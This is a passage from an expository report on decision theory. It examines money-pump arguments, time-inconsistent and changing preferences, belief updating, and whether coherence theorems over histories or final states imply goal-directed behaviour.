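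Another reply is that the couple's plan is wasteful if the man can compensate his partner. They might both do better by agreeing to go to Boston even if he misses the job, and that he will make it up to her. Garrabrant answers by supposing that the man has no efficient way to compensate her for such a large decision. Some critics also deny that a couple has preferences in the sense that a person does, and regard the rule as a way of settling disagreements.

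### Risks with no price

Gustafsson's example of a violation of continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent these preferences, because whatever finite utilities it assigned to the three outcomes, the second bar would outweigh a small enough risk of death.

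A trader can take advantage of her up to a point. Suppose she has two candy bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of sudden death. She would give up a fixed amount, say half a bar, to remove the risk, and would give up just as much if the risk were one in a trillion. The trader can therefore remove as small a risk as he likes and still ask for half a bar. Someone with the opposite attitude would give up a fixed amount for any chance, however tiny, of something wonderful. If she valued the prize infinitely more than anything else, she would give up any finite amount for that chance, which Gustafsson describes as fanatic.

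But each of them gets something for the half-bar. In one case in a billion it saves a life, so keeping it would not have been better in every outcome. Gustafsson therefore calls this only "almost a money-pump argument". The argument needs the premise that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its chances, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the premise that it won't pay for what it could have kept for free. He also mentions a rule that first minimizes the chance of the worst outcome, then breaks ties by the chance of the next worst, and so on. This rule satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on someone who follows it.

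Such agents need more than one scale, like the gold buyer who cared about weight only when purity was equal. A hospital administrator might put saving lives absolutely ahead of patients' comfort, and consider comfort only when choosing between budgets that save equally many people. No amount of comfort is worth a life to him, yet he need not waste anything. In practice, nearly every dollar available for comfort could instead slightly improve somebody's chance of survival, so he will hardly ever consider comfort. A utility function that counts only lives will then fit almost everything he does.

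## Preferences that change over time

Every agent so far has kept the same preferences throughout, including the diner, whose circular preferences stayed the same through all three swaps. An agent whose preferences change can make two choices that look wasteful together, although each made sense at the time. Whether it wasted anything depends on what changed between the choices, and sometimes on whether we judge by the earlier or the later preferences.

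### The fox and the rabbit

Aesop's fox tired himself out jumping for grapes, then gave up and said they were probably sour. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* adds a rabbit who can jump high enough and later offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee, but the fox refuses. Suppose leaping takes 2 units of the fox's energy, the rabbit charges 1 unit, and the grapes are worth $v$ units to the fox.

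Leaping makes sense only if $v$ is at least 2, because he gives up that much by leaping even if he is sure to reach the grapes. Refusing the rabbit makes sense only if $v$ is at most 1, so no value of $v$ satisfies both conditions.

| Plan | If the leap succeeds | If the leap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leap, and refuse the rabbit | $v - 2$ | $-2$ |
| Leap, and buy from the rabbit if the leap fails | $v - 2$ | $v - 3$ |
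| Never leap, and refuse the rabbit | 0 | 0 |

If $v$ is more than 1, he would do better to buy the grapes after a failed leap, and planning to do so changes nothing if the leap succeeds. If $v$ is 1 or less, he would do better never to leap, even if the leap would have succeeded. Whatever the grapes are worth, he could have followed a better plan, so his loss is not just bad luck.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the fox either wasted energy or missed out on grapes, and that no "(simple, time-independent) utility function" represents what he did. The qualifier "simple" is needed because a function over whole histories could fit even this fox by ranking a failed leap followed by a refusal above everything else.

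Their verdict also assumes that the fox learned nothing about the grapes before the rabbit arrived, was still as hungry, and got nothing out of the effort itself, unlike the woman who likes driving.

### Learning and wanting

Suppose sweet grapes are worth 6 to the fox and sour ones nothing, and he thinks sweet and sour are equally likely. The grapes are then worth 3 to him on average, so he should leap if he has more than a two-in-three chance of reaching them. After he fails, he sees a bird taste a grape and spit it out. He now thinks the grapes have only a one-in-ten chance of being sweet, which makes them worth 0.6, so he refuses to pay the rabbit 1. The same utility function fits both choices, even though his belief about the grapes has changed.

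The fox might instead have caught a mouse in the meantime. If grapes are worth 3 to him when he is hungry and 0.5 when he is full, he should again leap for them when hungry and refuse them once he is full. One utility function can cover this too, as long as the outcomes include how hungry he is when he eats the grapes.

We can test whether the fox's wants changed by asking what his earlier self would have wanted him to do later, given everything the later fox knows, including how full he is. The fox who saw the bird and the fox who caught the mouse both pass this test, since their earlier selves would have told them to refuse. A fox fails it if in the morning he wants to buy grapes from any rabbit who comes by that afternoon, but in the afternoon he no longer wants to, even though he has learned nothing new and is as hungry as he expected to be.

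Aesop's fox decided that some grapes were sour after he failed to reach them. He had no good reason to, because his failure was evidence only about how high he could jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say that his inability to get the grapes affected his prediction of their taste. He may have preferred sweet grapes to sour ones all along, in which case his preferences stayed the same and his beliefs were at fault.

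### Two meanings of "time-independent"

This report calls a utility function time-independent if the agent uses the same one at every moment of choice. The term could also mean that the date of a benefit makes no difference, but that isn't required here. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next still has a time-independent utility function if she ranks those two holidays the same way whenever you ask her.

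In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz considered how much weight he might attach to drinking champagne next September 26, either because that day is his birthday or because it is a certain length of time away. If the weight depends only on the date, it stays the same as the day approaches, but if it depends on how far away the day is, it changes, and he may no longer want to follow his original plan.

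Let $\lambda(n)$ be the weight someone gives to a benefit $n$ days away. To choose between a benefit $n$ days away and one that comes a day later, she multiplies the value of the first by $\lambda(n)$ and the value of the second by $\lambda(n+1)$, then compares the results. As time passes, $n$ shrinks, and her preference is sure to stay the same only if the ratio $\lambda(n+1)/\lambda(n)$ is the same for every $n$. If we call this ratio $k$ and set $\lambda(0) = 1$, then $\lambda(n) = k^n$, so she discounts the future at a constant rate. Strotz called this the harmony case and proved that, when weights depend on distance, it is the only case in which people are sure to confirm their earlier plans.

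Now let $u_t$ be the value of what she gets on day $t$. On day $\tau$, she judges a plan by

$$\sum_t k^{\,t-\tau} u_t = k^{-\tau} \sum_t k^t u_t.$$

The sum on the right doesn't depend on $\tau$, and multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the plans. So she cares about dates but ranks the plans the same way every day. She never pays to undo a swap merely because time has passed, so a trader can't profit by waiting for her to change her mind.

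She may still be extremely impatient. If she discounts by 10 per cent a day, a thousand pounds in a hundred days is worth less than three pence to her now. Accepting three pence instead wastes nothing by her own standards, either now or later, though most people would call it foolish.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Stationarity*: your ranking of two dated payments stays the same if both payments move by the same number of days.
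- *Time invariance*: your ranking stays the same if both payments and the day on which you judge them move together.
- *Time consistency*: your ranking stays the same if only the day on which you judge the payments moves.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, moving everything five days later and then moving the payments five days earlier has the same effect as moving only the day of judgement. If neither step changes your ranking, you are time consistent.

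Whether someone can use one ranking throughout depends on time consistency, not stationarity. Someone who values champagne more on her birthday than on other days can be time consistent without being stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example, in which you and your future self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. He thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. Conversely, someone who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate next month is stationary at both times but may reverse her plans.

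Halevy tested all three properties on first-year students in Canada. They chose between $100 and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, once when the $100 was available immediately and once when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent and 61 were not. Only 3 of the 61 fitted the standard explanation that people are always more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones and don't otherwise change. Another 25 had been equally patient at both distances on the first day but changed their answers four weeks later.

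These changes may not reflect a change in what the students wanted. Halevy suggests that some students may have been short of cash, as the fox was short of food before he caught the mouse. About a third of the students whose choices varied over time took every immediate payment on one of the lists. Inconsistent students also lost no money through repeated swaps, because only one of their two sets of answers counted, chosen by a coin toss.

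### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose someone gives full weight to whatever she gets today and half weight to everything later, however far away it is. This is a simple version of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. She holds a ticket that pays 10 on day 10, and a trader offers to swap it for one that pays 15 on day 11.

| Day of judgement | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 |
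|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 she prefers the larger payment by 2.5, so she pays 1 to switch. On day 10 she prefers the earlier payment by 2.5, so she pays 1 to switch back. She ends up with 8, when she could have kept her ticket and had 10, which she would have preferred on both days.

She can avoid this by foreseeing the second switch. On day 0, paying to switch and then switching back is worth $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 1) = 3.5$ to her, and keeping her ticket is worth 5, so she refuses. Strotz described people who don't foresee such reversals as spendthrifts. People who do foresee them can either bind themselves to their present plan or choose the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz called the latter "consistent planning", and it amounts to backward induction.

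She can lose money even when she foresees the trader's offers. Suppose she starts with the ticket that pays 15 on day 11, and knows that on day 10 the trader will offer her an immediate 10 if she hands over the ticket and pays a fee of 1. She would accept, because 9 today is worth more to her than 15 tomorrow. On day 0, however, she values that trade at only 4.5 and keeping the ticket at 7.5. If the trader offers on day 0 to stay away for a fee of 1, she pays, since she would rather have 6.5 than 4.5. She keeps her ticket but is 1 poorer than if she had refused both offers. The diner paid the waiter to leave her alone for the same reason, and a resolute person could again avoid paying.

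In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson finds that hyperbolic discounting gives consumers a motive to constrain their own future choices. Strotz noticed this motive in himself. He had his university pay his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He saw nothing irrational in such an arrangement. But if he had taken nine cheques and saved a quarter of each, he could have spent the same amount every month and kept the interest. Whether he passed up a free gain depends on whether that plan was available to someone who expected to spend the savings.

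The trader's profit also depends on having no competitors. If rivals drive his fee down to almost nothing, she can switch twice and lose almost nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, show that competition protects consumers with unusual preferences whom a monopolist could exploit. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) also argue that when trading is costly, people are likely to lose money this way only if they mispredict their own behaviour. The 2007 result assumes that what people consume at one time doesn't affect how much they value consumption at another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that consumers whose tastes change are generally open to money pumps, and gives a different condition under which markets protect them.

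### Whose loss it is

If an agent's preferences change, the definition of a dominated strategy doesn't specify whether to judge a strategy by the earlier preferences, the later ones or both.

With the two fees, it makes no difference. The same is true in a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's story about a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to become a conservative. At 20, he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, he can give another $50,000 to right-wing causes, and the two gifts would cancel each other out. He would rather make neither gift than both, and he will still think so at 60. But at 20 he prefers to sign, whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right, whatever he did earlier. So he makes both gifts and achieves nothing with $100,000. Foreseeing the second gift doesn't help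 him, because it gives him another reason to make the first.

Suppose instead that he will have no money left to give at 60. At 60 he will think the earlier gift was a waste, but at 20 he thinks it is the best possible use of the money. One could judge waste by his preferences at either age, or count as waste only what he would rather avoid at both ages.

The fox is not wasteful by the demanding standard if his wants really changed. Suppose grapes are worth 3 to him in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon, and his chance of reaching them is better than two in three. In the morning, he wants his later self to buy the grapes if he fails. In the afternoon, he wishes he had never leapt. Either change would be better by one self's standard and worse by the other's. Both selves would have preferred to wait for the rabbit and buy the grapes for 1, but he had no reason to expect a rabbit.

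Strotz thought the problem was as hard as comparing the interests of different people. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and he compared them to brothers who take turns dividing the income from a family estate, each with his own favourites. He saw no neutral way to decide whose choice should prevail. As a compromise, he would let people bind themselves to plans that start a couple of years in the future, because he trusted their judgement when no immediate pleasure was at stake.

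Brian Hedden goes further, according to Lenman in *Reasons without Humans*. He holds that rationality only places requirements on a person at a single time, and that your beliefs about your attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. On this view, the two noblemen are like strangers with opposite politics, who may each donate sensibly although their gifts cancel out. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends a similar view and worries that people mistake intentions for commitments. If you could still have decided otherwise, you may not get the benefits of commitment. Both noblemen may therefore be rational, but the money has still been spent without advancing either one's goals.

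Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that you choose on behalf of your past, present and future selves, giving some weight to the values of each. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* illustrates this with the decision whether to become a parent, which may change what you value. If the fox gives equal weight to his morning and afternoon values, the grapes are worth 1.75 to him all day, so he doesn't leap but does buy from the rabbit. He avoids the loss because the weights stay the same. If he always gives nine-tenths of the weight to his present self, the grapes are worth 2.75 in the morning and 0.75 in the afternoon, and he leaps and then refuses as before.

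Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions the usual practice of judging actions by the agent's preferences among outcomes. When temptation changes those preferences, the standard changes too, so it gives no basis for saying that someone who yields has chosen badly. Thoma proposes to judge by more basic desires, such as a desire for money, which may last while preferences among whole outcomes change. By this standard, the woman who paid two fees did badly because she wanted money all along. But she could have avoided the loss even with unstable preferences, for instance by ignoring them at a crucial moment. Thoma therefore concludes that the standard rules for orderly preferences apply only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable.

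Predictable changes of this kind are common. Parfit thought that most people would rather have already had a long operation than be about to have a shorter one, and that this was reasonable. Dougherty, in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shares the intuition but came to doubt it because of cases like this one. A coin toss has decided which course of surgery a patient will have, but he doesn't know the result. On Wednesday he will forget whether he had surgery on Tuesday. The doctors offer him one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each pill changes the length of Thursday's surgery.

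| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Surgery on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

The patient cares only about future pain, and will accept slightly more of it on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse possibilities. On Monday, heads would mean more pain to come, so he takes the first pill. By Wednesday, any pain on Tuesday is over and tails would mean more pain to come, so he takes the second pill too. He gets an extra minute of surgery however the coin landed, although on both days he would prefer taking neither pill to taking both.

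### When beliefs change

Changing your beliefs can also cost you money. In Yudkowsky's example of the rain and the cancelled match, you set all your prices at once. David Lewis devised an argument about how your prices should change once it rains.

Suppose, as in that example, that you think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and will pay 70 cents for the ticket that pays a dollar if there is a cancellation, with a refund if it stays dry. You also plan to lower your confidence in a cancellation to 50 per cent if it rains. A trader who knows this sells you the ticket today and, if it rains, buys it back for 50 cents. He also sells you, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if it rains, which is what you think it is worth.

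| Trade | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Match ticket | −20 cents | 0 |
| Rain ticket | +8 cents | −12 cents |
| Total | −12 cents | −12 cents |

If you planned to raise your confidence to 90 per cent, he could buy the match ticket from you today for 70 cents, sell it back for 90, and again make 12 cents whatever the weather. To be safe from both schemes, you must plan to price a cancellation at 70 cents if you learn that it is raining and nothing else. Writing $C$ for a cancellation and $R$ for rain, this gives the rule

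$$P_{\text{new}}(C) = \frac{P(C \text{ and } R)}{P(R)} = \frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.7,$$

which philosophers call conditionalization. If you follow it, your bets in the rain are the ones you would have chosen in advance for that case. You have then learned something without changing your wants, like the fox who watched the bird.

The trader has to know today how you will change your mind. In arguments of this kind, as Rabinowicz describes them in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, a clever bookmaker exploits an agent without knowing more than she does. If you have no settled policy for changing your mind, neither of you can tell whether he should buy or sell the match ticket today.

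In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a similar argument to defend a principle he called Reflection. It says that, supposing you will later be 50 per cent confident of something, you should be 50 per cent confident of it now, and likewise for any other number. If you would put the chance of a cancellation at 70 per cent on that supposition, the trader can sell you a ticket for 70 cents, buy it back for 50 cents if your later confidence is 50 per cent, and refund you if it isn't. The trader again adds a side bet on your future opinion, so that you lose money whatever that opinion turns out to be.

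The best-known objection comes from David Christensen, who in 1991 imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Even if you will take it and become confident, you should still think now that you can't fly. A trader could profit by buying a ticket from you today, for next to nothing, that pays $100 if you can fly, and selling it back to you for $99 once the drug takes effect. But your present opinion is sensible, and the fault lies with the opinion the drug will give you. Christensen also pointed out that a trader can exploit a married couple who disagree. If the wife will pay 70 cents for a ticket and the husband will sell the same ticket for 50, the trader makes 20 cents from them, even though neither spouse need be irrational.

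The couple can prevent this by talking to each other before they trade, even if they don't agree about anything. You can do something similar by predicting the prices you will accept later. If you expect to sell the match ticket for 50 cents in the rain, you can refuse to buy it for 70 cents.

But the trader can still charge you to stay away. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and the match is cancelled, and nothing otherwise. It is worth 42 cents to you today. If it rains, the trader will offer you 51 cents for it, and you will accept because you will then think it is worth only 50. There is a 60 per cent chance of rain, so the prospect of that sale is worth about 31 cents to you now. You will therefore pay him up to 11 cents not to make the offer, although you could keep the ticket for free by refusing to pay him now and refusing to sell later.

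## What the utility function ranks: end states or whole histories

Someone who flies from London to Paris for a weekend gets the weekend she wanted, though by Monday she is back home with several hundred pounds less. A description of only her location and money on Monday leaves out the weekend, so it makes her look like the diner who paid a cent and ended up with the slice of mushroom pizza she started with.

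We could call the diner's cent wasted only because we assumed that she cared about the slice and the money she ended up with, not about the swaps. If an agent can also care about how it gets to a result, it is hard to say which behaviour is wasteful or fails to fit a utility function.

### A utility function for any behaviour

A *state* is how things are at one moment, and a *history* is everything that happens from beginning to end. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history. This function doesn't assign every history the same number, it doesn't change over time, and the agent maximizes it perfectly. To cover what the agent would have done in other circumstances, the function can instead assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it is disposed to act.

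Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to criticize coherence arguments. As Ronny Fernandez restates the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing some utility function doesn't imply having a goal. A rock on a hillside, for example, maximizes the function that gives 1 to every history in which it lies there. Fernandez thinks the argument is sound but misses a connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goals.

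Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) applies the objection to a traveller like Omohundro's, who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility functions rank histories, the trip is evidence only that she likes histories that include round trips. Ngo adds that no theorem requires a utility function to rank states instead.

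The one exception is an agent that picks at random among all its options at every point. It could produce any available history, so it maximizes only utility functions that assign all those histories the same value.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still rule out some preferences between lotteries over histories. For example, a person's stated choices between such lotteries can violate independence. But as Ngo points out, these preferences are hypothetical and held at a single moment. Only one history happens, so nobody can watch an agent choose repeatedly between lotteries over the same set of histories.

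A utility function that fits the traveller's choices doesn't prove that she wasted nothing, because waste depends on what she wants. Suppose she would have taken a cheaper fare for the same round trip if offered one. The function that covers all her dispositions gives 1 to both the history in which she pays $150 because nothing cheaper is on offer and the history in which she pays $120. If that function described what she wants, she wouldn't mind which of the two happened. If she would much rather have paid $120, the function fits her choices but doesn't describe what she wants.

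### Redescribing the outcomes

In a more selective version of the objection, the agent splits one outcome into two so that its preferences no longer form a circle. John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because heights frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. He also prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences look circular, but Maurice replies that "staying at home" covers two outcomes, since staying is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains but not if he has turned down Rome.

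If he may always distinguish outcomes by what he turned down, his choices between pairs can never form a circle. The three pairs then contain six different outcomes, so he can assign a utility of 1 to the three he picks and 0 to the others. The diner with circular preferences could do the same with her pizzas.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may well be such a difference, so Maurice can keep his distinction. It's much harder to see why a slice of onion pizza should be better or worse because the alternative was pineapple.

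This limit depends on a view about which preferences are reasonable, but the criterion of waste takes an agent's values as given. If a diner hates eating mushroom after turning down pineapple, avoiding that sequence isn't wasteful by her standards, even if her preference seems strange.

It can be hard to find out whether Maurice cares about the difference between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. Nobody can offer him a direct choice between the two, because what he turned down depends on what he was offered. But he might pay a friend not to invite him to the mountains, so that he can stay at home without feeling like a coward. That would be evidence that he cares about the difference.

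Ngo argues that, strictly speaking, nobody returns to the same state. The traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people will call you inconsistent, even though you now get an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. People ignore such details, but no theorem requires an agent to. Ngo concludes that the claim that capable agents will look consistent is meaningful only if we sort outcomes by the features humans consider important. Instead of using formal consistency to predict behaviour, he prefers to ask, more loosely, how goal-directed an agent is. He later lost confidence in his two formal definitions, one for states and one for histories, but stood by the broad argument.

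An example from the discussion of *A confusion about preference orderings* shows that sorting outcomes this way doesn't require us to ignore the past or the date. Suppose a woman likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and Monday. She keeps paying to return to the same shirt, but each day she gets what she wants for that day. Now suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. She holds a ticket for a red shirt that day, swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and pays a dollar to get the red ticket back. On Monday she wears the shirt she would have worn anyway and has a dollar less.

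In both cases she ranks histories, grouped by which shirt she wears on which day and how much money she has. The second case is a money pump because the swaps matter to her only through their results. She could escape it only by caring about the swaps themselves.

### Values on the final state

John Wentworth replied to the triviality objection in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), and again with David Lorell in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They agree that any behavior fits some utility function over histories. In their view, a coherence argument should be about whether behavior fits a utility function over some specified set of things, and they choose states of the world at a final time.

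Wentworth illustrates this with a game. You start with a whole number from 0 to 99 and have ten turns. On each turn, you can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. A move that would take the number below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Your score depends only on the final number.

Let $u(s)$ be the score for ending in state $s$ at the final time $T$, and let $V_t(s)$ be the best score you can still reach from $s$ at time $t$. If $R_t(s)$ is the set of states you can move to next, then

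$$V_T(s) = u(s), \qquad V_t(s) = \max_{s' \in R_t(s)} V_{t+1}(s').$$

The value of a state is the highest value among the states you can reach next. For example, if your score is the final number, 97 is worth 99 with one turn left, because you can add 2. You can stay at 23 or move from it to 22, 25 or 70, so the value of 23 after five turns is the highest value among those four numbers after six turns.

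The relation holds whatever the final scores are, so you can find an error in a player's table of values by looking at a few entries, without knowing what the player is trying to achieve. Wentworth compares this to a list of Fibonacci numbers, each of which should be the sum of the two before it. If 3 and 5 are followed by 11, you know the list contains a mistake without looking at the rest of it.

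Wentworth says that a player who acts on a table that breaks the relation doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because a wrong table can still lead to the right moves. If every value after six turns were one point too high, the player would make the same choices. Examining the moves themselves is safer, as Wentworth goes on to do.

His example is an agent that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had. If the agent is maximizing the value of what it holds next, then

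$$V(\text{cookie}) \ge V(\text{pizza}) \ge V(\text{carrot}) \ge V(\text{cookie}),$$

so all three must have the same value. One could also require an agent to choose at random whenever two options tie. This agent never does, so each inequality would have to be strict, and no values would fit. Wentworth allows both treatments of ties. On the more lenient one, a non-constant function might still fit the agent if there are other things it could end up with.

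### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example. In their setting, nothing happens by chance, and the agent sees the whole state of the world. A *policy* gives the agent's next move for every state and every time. A policy is optimal for a utility function over final states if, from every state at every time, it leads to the best final state the agent can still reach.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only for a constant utility function, namely those whose choices contradict one another in a chain that connects all the final states. The proof is short if there are finitely many final states and the agent can reach each of them from somewhere. We draw an arrow from final state $f$ to final state $g$ if, from some state at some time, the policy leads to $f$ although the agent could have reached $g$.

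1. By the definition of an optimal policy, the policy is optimal for $u$ exactly when $u(f) \ge u(g)$ for every arrow from $f$ to $g$.
2. Suppose you can follow arrows from any final state to any other, perhaps through several more. Then each final state must have at least as high a number as every other, so they all have the same number, and $u$ is constant.
3. Suppose you can't. Put two final states in the same group if you can follow arrows from each to the other. There is more than one group, and the arrows between groups can't form a circle, because groups in a circle would have been a single group. You can therefore number the groups so that every arrow between them points from a higher number to a lower one. If each final state gets its group's number, the policy is optimal for a function that isn't constant.

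Wentworth and Lorell use the recursion instead. Suppose the agent can move to either $a$ or $b$ from each of two states, and the policy picks $a$ from one and $b$ from the other. If the policy is optimal, $a$ and $b$ must have the same value, so the final states the policy reaches from $a$ and from $b$ must also have the same value. They first define inconsistency as a reversal of this kind, but acknowledge later in the proof that circles such as cookie, carrot and pizza must also count.

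The theorem also extends to nearly optimal agents. If a policy always gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best available score, each arrow from $f$ to $g$ means that $u(f) \ge u(g) - \varepsilon$. Suppose there are $n$ final states and a chain of arrows leads from each one to every other. Then no two scores can differ by more than $(n-1)\varepsilon$, because a chain between two states needs at most $n-1$ arrows.

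### The agent that never moves

To prove that such policies exist, Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that can move from any state to any other at every turn but always stays where it is. If it starts in $A$, it ends in $A$ although it could have reached $B$, and if it starts in $B$, it ends in $B$ although it could have reached $A$. So there are arrows in both directions between every pair of final states, and only a constant utility function fits.

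This agent hasn't paid for anything. It passes up a free gain whenever it starts in a final state it likes less than another. If it likes no final state better than another, no policy would have been better than staying put. The prizewinner with a gap between Austin and Boston loses nothing if she behaves this way and keeps whichever free ticket she is given.

So the theorem alone isn't enough to identify waste. Suppose that each state consists of a city and an amount of money, and that the agent always has enough for the next fare. The table compares an agent that stays put with one that keeps travelling around the same three cities.

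| Moves available | Policy | Functions of the final state that fit | Waste if more money is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| To any city for free | Stay put | For example, more money is better | None |
| To any city and any amount of money for free | Stay put | Only constant ones | Passes up free money |
| To the next city for a dollar | Stay put | For example, more money is better | None |
| To the next city for a dollar | Keep travelling | For example, less money is better | Pays for nothing after a full circle |

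In the last row, a non-constant function of the final state fits the traveller who goes around in circles, because she behaves exactly like someone who wants to be poor. In the second row, only a constant function fits. Passing up free money is wasteful if that agent wants money, but it loses nothing if it is equally content with every state. So even if we restrict utility functions to final states, we can't tell whether an agent is wasteful from whether a non-constant function fits its behaviour. To identify waste, we have to assume that the agent wants something in particular, such as money.

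*A confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point about cycles. If a state includes everything the agent cares about, an agent that has returned to state $A$ is no worse off, even after going around the cycle ten thousand times. The loss appears only when we include money in the state, so that the agent goes from $A$ with $10 to $A$ with $7. Even then, going around the cycle is harmless if the agent can get the $3 back for free. The usual argument assumes that it can't, but the agent's preferences don't determine this.

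The theorem also combines choices that no single agent need ever make. Suppose that someone with a carrot and $10 would pay a dollar to swap it for a pizza, and that if she had started with a pizza and $10, she would have paid a dollar to swap it for a carrot. Then

$$u(\text{pizza}, 9) \ge u(\text{carrot}, 10) > u(\text{carrot}, 9) \ge u(\text{pizza}, 10) > u(\text{pizza}, 9),$$

where the strict inequalities assume that more money is better. No utility function that values money fits her. But if she starts with a carrot and chooses only once, she gets a pizza for a dollar, and there's nothing obviously wrong with that. She is sure to lose money only if somebody then offers her the carrot back and she pays again.

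Wentworth and Lorell see it as an advantage that their theorem doesn't involve trades or adversaries, since people often object that nobody will try to money-pump them. But the series of trades in a money pump is necessary because it makes one agent face choices that would otherwise belong to different starting points.

### Why only the end may count

The theorem requires that the agent get no rewards before the final time. Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 point each time it makes the move its policy prescribes, 0 for any other move, and nothing for the final state. Following the policy then earns the highest possible total, whatever the policy is. For example, the agent that stays put maximizes the number of turns on which it stays put.

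Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. If you can place charges anywhere, you can produce any field, so you can't rule out any pattern. But in a region without charges, many patterns are impossible. Similarly, they argue, a utility function constrains an agent's behaviour only where the agent isn't yet getting what it cares about and is steering towards something further away. Occasional rewards along the way don't matter much if there are long stretches without any.

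The choices must also be able to lead to the same state by different routes. A commenter on their theorem imagines an agent that goes to prize room A if it enters by the front door and to prize room B if it enters by the side door. These choices contradict each other if only the room matters. But both may be optimal if the agent gets three extra points for having walked straight ahead, because "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are then different final states. When every state includes its history, no two routes lead to the same state, so each route is the best way to reach its final state because it is the only way.

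This causes trouble even if we insist on final states, because the past leaves traces. Another commenter points out that, at the level of fundamental physics, someone who knew everything about the world today could in principle express a preference never to use their little finger as a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He regards this as a technicality, since different histories lead to the same result at any level that people can measure. For example, if you care about what a ledger records in 2050, you could ignore it for 25 years and then hack in and change the entries.

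Memories are a harder case, because they matter to ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent leaves a good place for a worse one, looks around and comes back. Ngo notes that this looks inconsistent unless the state includes the agent's memories, because otherwise the agent has gone to some trouble to return to where it was. Leaving memories out therefore makes learning look wasteful. But if the state includes every memory, the agent never returns to the same state, and nothing it does looks wasteful. The state has to include the information that is useful to the agent, but not the mere record of its route.

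Wentworth and Lorell call the lack of uncertainty the most important way in which their theorem is a toy. They think adding moves with random results would be easy, but the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, because assigning a value to each earlier state no longer makes sense. An agent that can't tell two states apart must make the same move in both, even when different moves would be best. It may also store information in the world, for example by leaving itself a note. The theorem also doesn't derive probabilities, which an argument for expected utility would have to do.

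Some commenters object that the theorem's result depends mostly on the choice of what the utility function ranks. The theorem assumes that the agent assigns utilities to final states, while von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences and derived the utilities. One commenter also doubts that looking far ahead makes that choice less arbitrary. Everything a system does has some distant effects, and with enough freedom in describing them, we can say that the system was aiming at them. For example, we could say that a rock rolling into a valley was aiming to get a rock into the valley.

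The reply on Wentworth and Lorell's side is that we need only a notion of distance in space and time, not a list of resources that matter, since a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must act much as if it were maximizing a function of things far away from it. This is plausible for a system we already know is planning for a distant result, but it doesn't tell us whether a given agent is such a system. The agent that never moves could be very good at planning but have no plans.

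### What "simple" leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares instead considered only "simple, time-independent" utility functions for Aesop's fox, to exclude functions tailored to him. The restriction can't do this until "simple" is defined.

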